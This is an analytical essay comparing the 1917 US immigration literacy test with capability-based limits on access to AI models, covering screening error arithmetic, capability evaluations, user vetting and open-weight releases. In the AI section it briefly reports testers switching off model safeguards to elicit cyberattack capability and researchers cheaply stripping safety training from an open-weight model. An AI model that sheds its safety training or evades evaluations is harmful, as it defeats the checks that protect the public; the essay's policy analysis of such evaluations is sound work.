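# The 1917 US immigration literacy test and capability-based limits on access to AI models

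## How a screening test works

The U.S. Congress' *Immigration Act* (1917) barred most immigrants over sixteen who could not read. Lawmakers used literacy as a stand-in for traits they wanted to keep out. Inspectors gave each newcomer a slip of thirty to forty everyday words to read, in a language the newcomer chose. Today AI companies and governments hold back some AI models, or limit who may use them, partly because of the models' test scores. What can anyone who wants to restrict AI models this way learn from the 1917 test?

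The 1917 literacy test screened immigrants, and capability-based limits screen AI models a century later. In both cases, screening goes wrong in ways that anyone can work out with simple arithmetic.

### Target trait, proxy, cutoff, gate

A screening test is meant to detect a property that is hard to observe, called the target trait. For an immigration official, this might be bad character. For someone deciding whether to release an AI model, it is the model's power to cause serious harm. The screener judges the target trait by something easier to observe, called the proxy. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) gives an example from banking. If people with more than two credit cards have had payment difficulties more often than people with one or two, a scoring program will rate everyone with three cards as more likely to become insolvent, including those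 who have never missed a payment.

A cutoff is the score or quantity at which the decision changes, and a gate is the rule that admits or stops entrants based on the result. In the literacy test, reading was the proxy, and the cutoff was being able to read the words on a slip.

*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) distinguishes the target a decision-maker wants to predict from a suspect trait, such as race or sex, that the law or ordinary morality says should not drive the decision. The same feature can be a proxy for both. In one example, a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its algorithm picks up who belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts insurance claims only because it correlates with the forbidden information. Postcodes are harder to judge because they predict loan repayment partly through income and wealth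 but also track race, so scholars who define "proxy" differently reach different verdicts on them. A reading test raises the same difficulty. Whether adults can read depends heavily on where they grew up, so officials who say they are screening for character may in practice be screening for country of birth.

### Two errors and a worked example

No proxy matches its target perfectly, so every screening test makes two kinds of error. It stops some harmless entrants (false positives) and admits some harmful ones (false negatives). Hinsch argues that more data cannot remove either kind entirely, because the features a test looks for will always be missing in some people who have the trait and present in some who don't.

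Suppose that 100 of 1,000 entrants have the unwanted trait. The test stops 60 of them and 270 of the other 900. So it stops 330 entrants, of whom 18 per cent have the trait, and lets in 40 others who have it.

This test is poor but has some value. It is twice as likely to stop a harmful entrant as a harmless one (60 per cent against 30), and it reduces the share of harmful people from 10 per cent of those who arrive to 6 per cent of those admitted. But an official who concludes that a person is harmful because the test stopped them will be wrong more than four times in five. This mistake is easy to make because "the test catches 60 per cent of harmful entrants" sounds much like "60 per cent of the entrants it catches are harmful".

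The general formula needs three quantities. Let *b* be the share of all entrants who have the trait (the base rate), *s* the share of those that the test stops, and *f* the share of harmless entrants that it stops. Then the share of stopped entrants who really have the trait is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

which in the example is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or 18 per cent. The base rate appears in both halves of the denominator, and it does most of the damage. The table keeps the same invented test and changes only how common the trait is, with 10,000 entrants so that the counts stay whole.

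| Entrants with the trait | Of these, stopped | Of these, admitted | Harmless entrants stopped | Share of stopped entrants with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 2,700 | 18% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 2,970 | 2% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 2,997 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the screening test rejects about 500 harmless entrants for each harmful one, and it misses four of the ten harmful entrants.

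A more accurate test helps less than one might hope. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) ran this kind of calculation for lie detectors, assuming an accuracy well above what the machines achieve in the field. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who fail would be guilty, depending on the cutoff. Among 10,000 employees of security agencies, ten of them spies, between 95 and 99.5 per cent of those who fail would be innocent of spying. Accuracy, cutoff and base rate together determine the ratio of false alarms to real catches, and the base rate mattered most by a wide margin.

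If a test's accuracy is fixed, moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the people running the invented gate make it strict enough to stop 80 of the 100 harmful entrants. It might then also stop 500 of the 900 harmless ones. If they loosen it, it might stop only 90 harmless entrants, but also only 30 harmful ones.

The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The original gate stops 4.5 harmless entrants for every harmful one, so it is worth having only if admitting a harmful entrant does more than 4.5 times the damage of wrongly stopping a harmless one. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the figure is roughly 500. Stopping that many harmless entrants could still be sensible to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be a terrible way to prevent petty theft. The National Research Council treated this weighing as a value judgement,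 best left to elected officials or the people they appoint. It also warned that agencies with an imperfect screen may come to trust it and relax their other precautions.

Officials who run a screening test learn more from experience about the harmful entrants they admit than about the harmless ones they stop. In this example, they see only that 330 entrants were stopped and 670 admitted. Over time they may discover that some of the 670 were harmful, but they will hardly ever discover that 270 of the 330 were harmless, because those entrants had no chance to show it.

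### What a test of an AI model measures

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can estimate it before training begins, which makes it convenient as an early warning, but it only indirectly measures what the finished model can do.

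A capability evaluation directly tests what a model can do, often in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biology. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one that British and American government testers ran on Kimi K3. The testers had the model attack a simulated corporate network, where a complete intrusion takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

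Even with results this concrete, somebody has to choose the cutoff. Kimi K3 would be blocked if the cutoff were finishing the intrusion even once, but not if it were finishing at least half the time.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. For the American models, they switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such requests, because they wanted to find the most each model could do. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, extra tools and sometimes further training. Weak elicitation produces low scores, and therefore false negatives. An immigrant had to do well on the 1917 reading test to get in, whereas a gatekeeper may want to stop a model that does well on a cyberattack test. A developer eager to release the model therefore has little incentive to find its best performance.

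Some evaluations test people as well as models. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much a model helps by comparing how well people do a task with it and without it, for instance with only an ordinary internet connection. Such comparisons matter because standard benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

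Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider capability a better proxy for risk than training compute. They call compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would let capability trigger most decisions about safety measures. Ideally, a gatekeeper would estimate the risk directly, meaning how likely a given harm is and how bad it would be. Aviation regulators do this, with a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this use. Developers have mostly settled on capability too, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

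Capability is also closer to what its test is meant to screen for than literacy was. A model that completes a simulated break-in has practiced part of what people fear, whereas being unable to read a slip of paper is not part of the bad character that the literacy test was supposed to detect.

### Three meanings of "restricting access to AI"

People use "capability-based limits on access" to mean at least three different policies, which don't all screen the same person or thing. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) object that people debating open and closed models usually confuse how capable a system may become with who may obtain a given capability.

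A developer or government can withhold a model, either permanently or until it has better safeguards. Here the entrant is the model, the target trait is its ability to cause serious harm, and the proxies are training compute and evaluation scores. A false positive is a harmless model that is withheld, so people who would have put it to good use cannot.

When a developer vets users, it releases the model only to people or organisations it has checked or chosen, and these applicants become the entrants. Anthropic, a US developer, has shared its Mythos model in this way with institutions that meet its security requirements, and *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no African institution among them. The target trait is now the applicant's likelihood of misusing the model or letting it leak. The model's own test score may be the reason for vetting applicants,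 but it cannot distinguish a trustworthy applicant from a dangerous one, so the gatekeeper needs a second set of proxies, such as identity, employer or security arrangements. If most applicants are honest, as seems likely, the results fall near the bottom of the table above, where nearly everyone the gate stops is harmless.

The third policy bars a country or a nationality, as the US government did in June 2026 when it required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. The entrant is again a person or an organisation, but the policy excludes them by nationality without examining the individual case, so someone who poses no threat has no test they can pass to gain access.

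In practice these policies overlap. Toh and Jain propose screening users more closely for more capable models. Deliberately limited models would be open to anonymous users, stronger ones would require registration, and frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations.

Screening users, by record or by passport, works only if the developer still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download and run on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, and that after release it can no longer choose the users, watch what they do or withdraw the model. The developer can therefore limit access only by deciding not to publish.

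The model people end up using may also differ from the one that passed the test. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 in computing. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the cutoff for open-weight releases more cautiously than for models they keep on their own servers. For a test of any given accuracy, a more cautious cutoff means that more harmless models will stay unpublished.

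## Why Congress chose a reading test, 1896 to 1917

Congress argued about a reading test for immigrants for twenty years before one became law. Supporters said at various times that the test would keep out criminals and paupers, protect American wages, preserve the country's racial character or reduce the number of arrivals. These goals target different traits, and the ability to read is a better proxy for some of them than for others.

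Support for a reading test grew as immigration changed. Goldin (1994), in *The Political Economy of Immigration Restriction in the United States*, puts the share of immigrants from southern, central and eastern Europe at 35 per cent in 1890 and 56 per cent in 1896. Americans called these arrivals the new immigrants, and a much smaller share of them could read. Petit (2004), in *Breeders, Workers, and Mothers*, quotes the illiteracy rates that Congress had in 1896, which were 53 per cent for immigrants from Italy, 40 per cent for Poland, 3.5 per cent for England and 2.5 per cent for Germany. A reading test would therefore serve anyone who wanted fewer Italians and Poles, whatever their reason.

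### Lodge names the nationalities

Henry Cabot Lodge, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, argued for a reading test in a Senate speech on 16 March 1896, printed in the Congressional Record. The law already barred paupers, convicts, people with certain diseases and labourers hired abroad under contract. Lodge wanted to add "the totally ignorant".

His bill required every immigrant over 14 to read and write five lines of the U.S. Constitution in a language of their choice. Inspectors would keep the passages on numbered slips in a closed box. Each immigrant would draw a slip unseen, read it aloud and copy it out in front of the inspectors, who would then return it and shake the box. If someone failed, the inspectors had to record which slip they had drawn. The bill exempted only the aged parents and grandparents of admissible immigrants.

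Lodge said his committee had looked for the method that would shut out the most undesirable immigrants and the fewest desirable ones. Besides the reading test, it considered two other methods. A heavy tax on every arrival would certainly work but was "undiscriminating". Making American consuls certify emigrants before they sailed would have needed many more consuls and caused quarrels with foreign governments.

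Lodge told the Senate that the reading test would most affect Italians, Russians, Poles, Hungarians, Greeks and Asians, and would have little or no effect on Germans, Scandinavians, the French and people from English-speaking countries. He presented this as a merit of the bill.

To show that these were the right people to exclude, he mostly compared nationalities. He said those with many illiterates also supplied many slum-dwellers, criminals, paupers and "birds of passage", who worked in America for a season and took their wages home. But such comparisons don't show whether, for example, the illiterate Italians were the ones committing the crimes. If literate Italians were just as likely to go to prison, a reading test would reduce crime only by reducing the number of Italians.

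Lodge's last argument was about race, and it fits badly with a test of education. After a few paragraphs on wages, he turned to what he called a graver danger, that the new immigrants would change the character of the "English-speaking race". He believed that moral character inherited over centuries made a race. He argued that an Indian could absorb the learning of Oxford and sit in the British Parliament and still not become an Englishman, because the differences between them "do not rest upon the intellect". If Lodge was right, teaching an Italian to read would not make him a better citizen, and the reading test was useful mainly for identifying immigrants by nationality.

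Some of his allies treated it that way. According to Petit, the House had accepted reading in English "or some other language", but when negotiators reconciled the House and Senate bills in 1897, they changed this to English or the language of the immigrant's native country. Lorenzo Danford, a representative from Ohio, admitted that the aim was to exclude Russian Jews, many of whom could read Yiddish or Hebrew but not Russian and so would have passed the House's version. The change was later removed from the bill.

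### Organised labour's argument

Trade unions, by contrast, wanted the test to protect wages. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main union federation, endorsed it in 1897, after several years of depression and high unemployment. Goldin quotes the AFL's 1898 letter to Congress, in which it complained that employers were importing labourers to reduce wages and "thereby our standard of living".

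The AFL explained its support for restriction more fully in the Immigration Commission's *Statements and Recommendations Submitted by Societies and Organizations* (1911). It denied believing that immigrants were inferior, and expected their children to reach the level of the best American citizens within a generation. It called its position "simply a case of the self-preservation of the American working classes", and argued that newcomers used to poverty could underbid American workers and still save money. The miners' leader John Mitchell added that if tariffs protected American manufacturers from foreign goods, the law should protect American workers from an excessive supply of foreign labour.

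The unions, then, were targeting willingness to work for low pay. Inability to read is a plausible but indirect proxy for that. People who cannot read usually have few skills to sell, but a literate labourer with no savings can undercut wages just as well. Mitchell's article was mainly about a different rule, under which an immigrant should normally arrive with at least $25. He reasoned that a man with no money has to take the first job at any wage, while one with some savings can hold out for the going rate. Goldin notes that a 1906 bill contained a $25 requirement, worth about nine weeks' pay for a low-skilled worker in southern or eastern Europe. Congress dropped it, and of the two measures that could have cut immigration sharply, only the reading test got serious attention.

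The Immigration Restriction League, a Boston group that worked closely with Lodge, asked the Immigration Commission for a reading test on social, economic and eugenic grounds, and complained that the country chose its imported bulls and ewes more carefully than its immigrants. The League also printed the replies to letters it had sent to prominent citizens. Fenimore Chatterton, a former governor of Wyoming, wanted to ban immigration altogether and backed tests because he could not get a ban. G. W. Beaman, a retired navy paymaster, supported the League's aims but opposed the reading test because it would keep out "bone and sinew" that the country needed.

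### Twenty years of votes

The test came close to passing several times, and Goldin's chronology shows how close. These were the votes that decided its fate:

| Date | Chamber | For the test | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1897 | House | 217 | 36 | Passed |
| February 1897 | Senate | 34 | 31 | Passed; President Cleveland vetoed the bill |
| March 1897 | House | 195 | 37 | Overrode the veto; the Senate did not act and the bill died |
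| January 1898 | Senate | 45 | 28 | Passed |
| December 1898 | House | 101 | 104 | Refused to consider the bill |
| June 1906 | House | 116 | 128 | Replaced the test with a commission of inquiry |
| February 1913 | House | 213 | 114 | Failed to override President Taft's veto |
| February 1915 | House | 261 | 136 | Failed to override President Wilson's first veto |
| February 1917 | House | 287 | 106 | Overrode Wilson's second veto |
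| February 1917 | Senate | 62 | 19 | Overrode Wilson's second veto; the test became law |

An override needs two-thirds of those voting, and the House fell a few votes short in both 1913 and 1915. In 1898 the test would have got through if two members had changed sides, and William McKinley, the new president, had run on a platform that called for it. Goldin warns against making too much of the narrow 1898 margin, because 150 members did not vote.

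In 1906 a count of members showed a considerable majority for the literacy test, according to GG Archives' *Recent History of Immigration and Immigration Restriction* (1913), but Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, helped its opponents replace it with an inquiry. The resulting Immigration Commission had three senators (including Lodge), three representatives and three members chosen by the president.

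The Commission's report, which ran to more than forty volumes, listed seven ways of restricting immigration, including quotas and a money test. A majority of members called reading and writing "the most feasible single method of restricting undesirable immigration". They reached this view only after intense debate, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A 1911 Report Set America On a Path of Screening Out ‘Undesirable’*. The racial theorist Madison Grant expected the test to exclude people of low social, physical and mental quality. Others thought it would exclude the labourers who had made America's steel and built its railways. Calling the test feasible did not settle this disagreement, because officials could run it and Congress could vote for it even if it was not good at telling desirable immigrants from undesirable ones.

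### Wages or race?

Historians disagree about which motive came first. In *Race or Politics?* (2017), Gratton argues that the movement began as a search for working-class votes. In his account, the Republican Party saw that workers, including earlier immigrants and their children, resented competition from newcomers, and turned that resentment into policy. Gratton denies that restrictionists in the 1890s had a biological theory of race to work from. Among other evidence, he cites Lodge, who was already calling for new immigration laws in 1888 in *The Laster*, a shoe workers' paper, and was linking restriction to the tariff in campaign speeches.

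Petit considers race the main motive for the test. She finds that in the debates of 1896 and 1897, supporters and opponents alike regarded southern and eastern Europeans as racially different, and everyone in Congress understood that the bill was as much about the racial make-up of the citizenry as about its education. The website Immigration History similarly describes the Commission's later work as an attempt to give a belief in racial hierarchy a scientific basis. King's *A Less Intelligent Class* treats the reading test, eugenic admission standards and quotas by nationality as parts of a single campaign.

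Part of the dispute is about what "race" meant. Lodge's speech partly supports Gratton. Lodge said that pure races did not matter for practical purposes, and that the English-speaking race was the product of climate, wars, migrations and industry. The League's comparison with cattle-breeding came fourteen years later, which fits Gratton's view that biological arguments entered the debate late. But Lodge also warned that a "lower race" could destroy the qualities of a higher one by "breeding them out", and told the Senate that this mattered more than wages. The attempt to exclude Jews who could read is also hard to explain by wages alone. One congressman who defended it said they were unfit for the duties of citizenship.

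To help explain the House vote of 1915, Goldin compared cities by how much the wages of skilled union trades had risen since 1907. Outside the South, an extra 13 per cent rise in wages was associated with 12 percentage points less support for restriction. The immigrant share of the population mattered even more. Support for the test was strong where the foreign-born made up between 10 and 30 per cent of a city, but above about 30 per cent almost every representative voted against it. Other workers, it seems, could be worried by immigrants who were not yet numerous enough to elect their own congressman. These factors together account for less than a third of the variation between cities, so other motives may have mattered a good deal.

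Wage effects also explain support for the test less well in the 1890s than in 1915. Goldin found that a one-percentage-point rise in a city's foreign-born share generally lowered wages by 1 to 1.5 per cent in the early twentieth century, but had no such effect between 1890 and 1897. When the House first passed the test, workers had good reason to fear unemployment, but immigrants were not yet measurably lowering wages.

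Wages explain even less about the votes of the South, which had few immigrants. Most southern representatives opposed the test in 1898. By 1915 they backed it by 118 to 16, counting members who paired their votes with absent colleagues. Without that switch, the test would not have had even a simple majority in the House. Goldin thinks the most obvious explanation is racial hostility, which southern politicians now extended to the new immigrants. The South may also have wanted to deny northern factories cheap labour and northern states the extra seats in Congress that came with a growing population. Goldin cannot separate these explanations.

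I find it hard to see why one motive must have come first.

A reading test suited union members who wanted fewer unskilled workers, southerners who wanted fewer Italians, and people like Chatterton who wanted fewer immigrants of any kind. They could all support the same bill without agreeing on what the test was supposed to detect.

### Quality, purpose and opportunity

In his veto of February 1913, William Howard Taft relied on a letter from Charles Nagel, his Secretary of Commerce and Labor, that described this shift in reasons. The American Presidency Project's *Message to the Senate Returning Without Approval* (1913) includes the letter. Nagel wrote that supporters had first defended the test as a way of selecting better immigrants, but had since dropped that argument and now defended it as a practical way to reduce cheap labour "by indirection". He thought Congress should not pass a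 drastic measure on "a ground which is untrue" and for "a reason which we are unwilling to assert".

Nagel was right to doubt that the test selected well. The Restriction League itself said that only about one-fifth of foreign-born criminals were illiterate, so a reading test would have missed about four in five. Nagel reported that about 25 per cent of arriving immigrants were illiterate, but only about 13 per cent of foreign-born residents of states such as New York and Massachusetts. The second figure is the fairer comparison because the criminals were also already living in the country. By that measure, the criminals were about one and a half times as likely to be illiterate as other immigrants. This rough estimate ignores differences in age and sex, but it suggests that illiteracy was a weak proxy for criminality. Even if one immigrant in ten were a criminal, about 85 per cent of the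 people the test stopped would be innocent.

Woodrow Wilson made the objection more general in his first veto, *Veto of Immigration Legislation* (Wilson, 1915). He said that the country had until then turned people away for disease, inability to support themselves or a personal record that made them a likely menace, all of which were tests of quality, character or fitness. He called the new tests "tests of opportunity" because they shut out people who had never had the chance of schooling, whatever their character, purposes or natural ability, even though many were coming partly to find it. He concluded that the object of such provisions was "restriction, not selection".

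Two years later, in *Veto Message*, Wilson (1917) stated the principle more carefully, arguing that nobody could object in principle to tests of quality and purpose, but people could object to tests of opportunity. A test of quality concerns what an immigrant is like, and a test of purpose concerns why they have come. A test of opportunity mostly shows what kind of place they left.

Wilson made two separate objections. The first was that experience had not shown illiterate immigrants to be undesirable as such. If it had, the test would have been more accurate, but it would still have faced his second objection, that it penalised people for something they could not help. The older rules that Wilson accepted also penalised bad luck, since poor people are more likely to be ill and nobody chooses to catch a disease. But a contagious disease is itself the danger an inspector wants to keep out,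 whereas illiteracy was only a proxy.

According to Petit, some members of Congress argued that illiteracy was itself the problem, because a democracy needs voters who can read, but this was not the main theme of the 1896–97 debate. The argument supports a reading test before citizenship better than one at the port. The gap between Nagel's 25 and 13 per cent suggests that many immigrants learned to read after they arrived, although it may partly reflect who stayed and who went home.

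Wilson's appeal to public opinion was weaker. In 1915 he asked whether any party had ever campaigned on restriction and won. McKinley's Republicans had done so in 1896, although that election was mainly about currency and tariffs. Wilson also had political reasons for his veto, since he had made promises to immigrant voters in 1912. He left the argument about a mandate out of his second veto.

The 1917 bill excused people fleeing religious persecution from the reading test if they could satisfy an immigration officer or the Secretary of Labor that they qualified. In his veto message that year, Wilson made the new complaint that this would require officials to judge the laws of foreign governments, which could cause serious diplomatic trouble. Yet in 1915 he had attacked the earlier bill for nearly closing the door to political refugees. A test with no exceptions turns away people whom almost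 everyone would want to admit, but each exception requires officials to use the kind of judgement that a simple test was meant to avoid.

### The case for a simple test

Supporters could reply to Wilson that a test of quality or purpose would be hard to run. An inspector judging a stranger's character at a busy port would have little to go on beyond appearance, manner and a few answers, which would leave plenty of room for prejudice or bribery. With a reading test, all immigrants faced much the same task, and observers could see whether they had passed. Families could also find out whether they were likely to pass before they sold their belongings and sailed.

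Lodge's box of slips was a serious attempt to keep inspectors from manipulating the test. An inspector could not pick an easy passage for one person and a hard one for another, and the record of failed slips would let a superior check the decision. Southern literacy tests for voters gave local registrars wide discretion over who passed, much more than Lodge's design gave inspectors. Mississippi had introduced its test in 1890 to keep Black citizens, and some poor whites, from voting, and six more southern states had one by 1908.

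The test would have been more expensive and easier to corrupt than it sounded. Nagel expected it to cost the government up to an extra million dollars a year. Every port would need access to an interpreter for any language or dialect, and American officials could check the interpreter's honesty in only a few languages. The family rules in the 1913 bill would also have had odd results. A father who could read might bring in a wife and daughters who could not, but if the father could not read, his whole family would be excluded even if all the others could.

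These were mostly problems of administration, and a better-funded or better-run service might have solved them. Even then, treating everyone alike would not have made reading a good sign of honesty or willingness to work. The supporters' reply is more convincing if the aim was only to admit fewer unskilled workers, or fewer people from certain countries, since a crude test can do that as long as many of them cannot read. But a numerical limit reduces admissions more directly, and Congress adopted one in 1921, after rising literacy in Europe had made the test less effective.

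## What the reading test did, 1917 to 1924

Between May 1917, when the reading test began, and the middle of 1920, American officials turned away 5,083 people because they could not read. This figure is from Unrau's *Historic Resource Study (Historical Component)* (1984), a National Park Service history of the Ellis Island immigration station. The Immigration Commission's data had implied that a test would keep out more than a quarter of a million people a year. Most scholars have concluded that the test came too late to matter much, because by 1917 many more Europeans could read.

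Officials counted only the people they rejected, so their figures omit anyone who stayed at home because of the test or whom a shipping agent refused to carry. Measuring the test's effect requires estimating how many people would have come without it, and the First World War makes that very hard.

### The slip and the exemptions

The rules are in section 3 of the Immigration Act, formally the U.S. Congress' *An Act To regulate the immigration of aliens* (1917). They applied to everyone over sixteen who was physically able to read. The Labor Department prepared the slips of 30 to 40 words, and an immigrant could ask for one in a major language or a dialect. Unlike Lodge's bill of 1896, the act did not require anyone to write. Congress specified that Hebrew and Yiddish counted, so officials could not shut out Russian Jews as some congressmen had attempted in 1897.

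Many close relatives were exempt from the test. A citizen, a legal resident or an admissible immigrant could bring in an illiterate wife, mother, grandmother, or unmarried or widowed daughter, and a father or grandfather over 55. Husbands, brothers, sisters and sons over 16 were not exempt. The exemption for people fleeing religious persecution covered discriminatory laws as well as overt acts. Congress also excused residents of at least five years who returned within six months of leaving. Political refugees still had to pass the test, although a conviction for a purely political offence did not bar them from entry.

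Congress barred most people from much of Asia whether or not they could read. The same section excluded people born inside an area marked out by latitude and longitude, later known as the Asiatic Barred Zone, which took in India, Burma, Siam, Afghanistan and most of the East Indies. Earlier laws already excluded Chinese labourers, and Japan had agreed not to issue passports to its own labourers. Merchants, students, teachers, doctors and some other professionals could still come from the zone. An Indian farm worker who read three languages could not, although an Italian farm worker needed to read only a few dozen words in one language.

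### At Ellis Island

Frederick Wallis, the commissioner in charge of the station, described the procedure in 1921 in *Treating Incoming Aliens As Human Beings*. Inspectors dealt with most cabin passengers on board ship, but passengers in steerage, the cheapest class, had to go to the island. Doctors examined them first, turning back their eyelids to check for trachoma, a contagious eye disease. Those who passed went upstairs to a hall with twenty or thirty tall desks, each staffed by an inspector, an interpreter and a guard or matron. The inspector checked their passports, gave them something to read and asked about work. Immigrants could be excluded as contract labourers if they had already arranged a job, or as likely public charges if they had no means of earning a living.

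The reading was usually a psalm or another Old Testament passage. A psalm was a questionable choice because someone who knew it by heart might recite it without being able to read. Anyone who failed went before a Board of Special Inquiry, which examined doubtful cases.

Wallis thought the test had failed. He described a Czechoslovak blacksmith who could not read but arrived with a wife who could. A man who could read was allowed to bring in an illiterate wife, but there was no such exemption for husbands, so officials admitted the wife and the couple's two children and sent him back. A young Jewish woman failed the test because she had stayed at home and worked to pay for her brothers' and sisters' schooling. They could read, and officials ordered her deported without them. These were the people Wilson had in mind when he called reading a test of opportunity. Yet 23 communists whom the government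 had recently deported from Ellis Island could each read three to five languages.

Passing the test did not guarantee admission either. *Closing the Gates* (Ganguli and Withrow, 2024) describes Girolama De Marco, an Italian widow who landed in July 1917 with two children. She and her elder daughter proved they could read and write. Officials still ordered the family deported as likely to become public charges, and relented only after her late husband's relatives testified on appeal.

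Wallis's list of exemptions also includes farm labourers from Mexico and Canada, whom Congress had not mentioned. But Congress had let the Commissioner General of Immigration, with the Secretary of Labor's approval, set terms for temporarily admitting people whom the law would otherwise exclude. The Labor Department could therefore waive the test for Mexican farm workers, many of whom were presumably the kind of low-paid labourers the trade unions had wanted the test to keep out.

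Wallis reported that officials had also admitted thousands of illiterate people without waivers, under the exemptions or on bond, and that foreigners could avoid the test by signing on as seamen and deserting in port. One nation's steamships had lost 2,000 seamen this way in New York in less than ninety days.

### Fines on steamship companies

Congress gave shipping companies a strong reason to do some of the screening themselves. If a company brought in someone who could not read and had no exemption, it had to pay a $200 fine, refund the fare and take the person home. According to the 1906 wage figures Goldin used, $200 was more than a year's pay for an unskilled worker in southern or eastern Europe. The ship could not leave port until officials had settled the matter or the company had left a deposit.

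The fine applied only if the Secretary of Labor decided that reasonable precautions would have revealed the problem before the ship sailed. It would have been hard for a company to claim it didn't know, because its officers had to record whether each foreign passenger could read, and the captain or a senior officer had to swear that he believed none of them belonged to an excluded class.

Goldin thinks companies probably gave passengers a reading test in European ports, much as they already checked them for disease, but she says she does not know whether or how they did. Ganguli and Withrow found some indirect evidence. After the Act passed, the Fabre Line, which carried immigrants to Providence, Rhode Island, announced that it might have to run fewer ships there because its records showed that 40 per cent of its passengers were illiterate. The Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, which mainly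 served the Caribbean, complained that its agents had not had time to learn the new rules. It had also begun asking steerage passengers for a $30 deposit, which it insisted was to make sure they had enough money to land and was always returned. Neither case shows what happened when an illiterate person tried to buy a ticket in Naples.

Goldin reports that in 1917 the government fined companies for only 192 illiterate immigrants, out of almost 300,000 arrivals. Ganguli and Withrow give 192 as the number of people excluded in the test's first year, but a company could escape the fine for a passenger whom inspectors rejected. Comparing 192 with 300,000 is also misleading, because the larger figure appears to cover the fiscal year ending on 30 June 1917, and the test was in force for only the last eight weeks of it.

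### The forecast and the count

The forecast was based on what immigrants had told officials about their own literacy. Among immigrants aged fourteen and over who arrived between 1899 and 1910, 33.4 per cent of eastern Europeans and 44.9 per cent of southern Europeans said they were illiterate. Goldin calculates that a test would have cut the number of new immigrants by 37.4 per cent in 1907, the peak year for immigration. Ganguli and Withrow give the Commission's own forecast as 30 per cent.

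Both figures assume that the test would have applied to everyone who said they could not read. But Congress exempted many wives, mothers and daughters, and women were less likely than men to be able to read. Goldin points out that the Commission also grouped all ages together, which further complicates the forecast because younger adults were more literate than older ones.

Even allowing for this, officials rejected very few people under the test. In the year to June 1920 they turned away 1,639 people at ports of entry because they could not read, according to Wallis, and deported another 171 who had already entered. The country admitted about 430,000 immigrants that year, or roughly 260 for each person turned away. Older rules excluded many more. In Unrau's figures for the 1920s, officials rejected 8,202 people who could not read and 37,175 whom they considered likely to become public charges.

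If a third of the people who wanted to come from southern and eastern Europe had been illiterate, and all of them had sailed and faced the test, inspectors would have had to reject tens of thousands a year. Some of the people missing from the rejections must have been exempt, and others had learned to read. The rest either never sailed or got in some other way. We cannot work out the size of each group from the number of rejections, because that number would be near zero whether everyone could pass the test or the test deterred everyone who would have failed.

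### An estimate from passenger lists

Ganguli and Withrow looked for the missing people in the passenger lists of ships that reached Ellis Island. Their main analysis runs from September 1916 to June 1917. It covers about five months before the Act passed on 5 February 1917, the three months until the test took effect on 5 May, and the eight weeks after that.

The researchers did not know which passengers could read, because nobody had digitised that column of the passenger lists. Instead, they divided 23 countries by schooling, classing a country as low-literacy if more than 30 per cent of its people aged 15 to 64 had never been to school. They then counted arrivals from each country in each of 21 two-week periods.

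The difference-in-differences method compares the change in arrivals from low-literacy countries with the change from more literate ones. The war was reducing immigration from almost everywhere, so a fall in arrivals from Italy is by itself little evidence of the law's effect. But if the war affected both groups equally, any extra fall in the low-literacy group should be due to the law.

After 5 May, the logarithm of arrivals was 0.647 lower than before the Act in the high-literacy countries, and a further 1.198 lower in the low-literacy ones. A change in logarithms becomes a ratio when *e*, which is about 2.718, is raised to that power:

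*e*^(−0.647) ≈ 0.52

*e*^(−1.198) ≈ 0.30

If a typical high-literacy country had been sending 100 people every two weeks, it now sent about 52. A low-literacy country that also started at 100 would have fallen to 52 if it had followed the same path, but it fell to about 16. That is about 70 per cent below 52, which is the fall Ganguli and Withrow report. The margin of error is wide, with a standard error of 0.390 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 35 per cent to one of about 86 per cent.

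They found no significant extra change between February and May, so there was apparently no general rush to arrive before the deadline. Leaving out Italy, the largest source of immigrants, reduced the estimate only slightly, to 67 per cent. The extra fall was also about 67 per cent for men, and for women it was 52 per cent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The law excused so many wives and daughters that a smaller effect on women would be expected, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differed.

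Ganguli and Withrow checked whether an ordinary seasonal change could explain their result by repeating the analysis as if the law had passed in February 1916 and taken effect that May, a year before the real dates. In this placebo test, they found no significant fall in arrivals from low-literacy countries. The result is reassuring, but the test is not very powerful because their records begin in January 1916, only about a month before the imaginary law passed.

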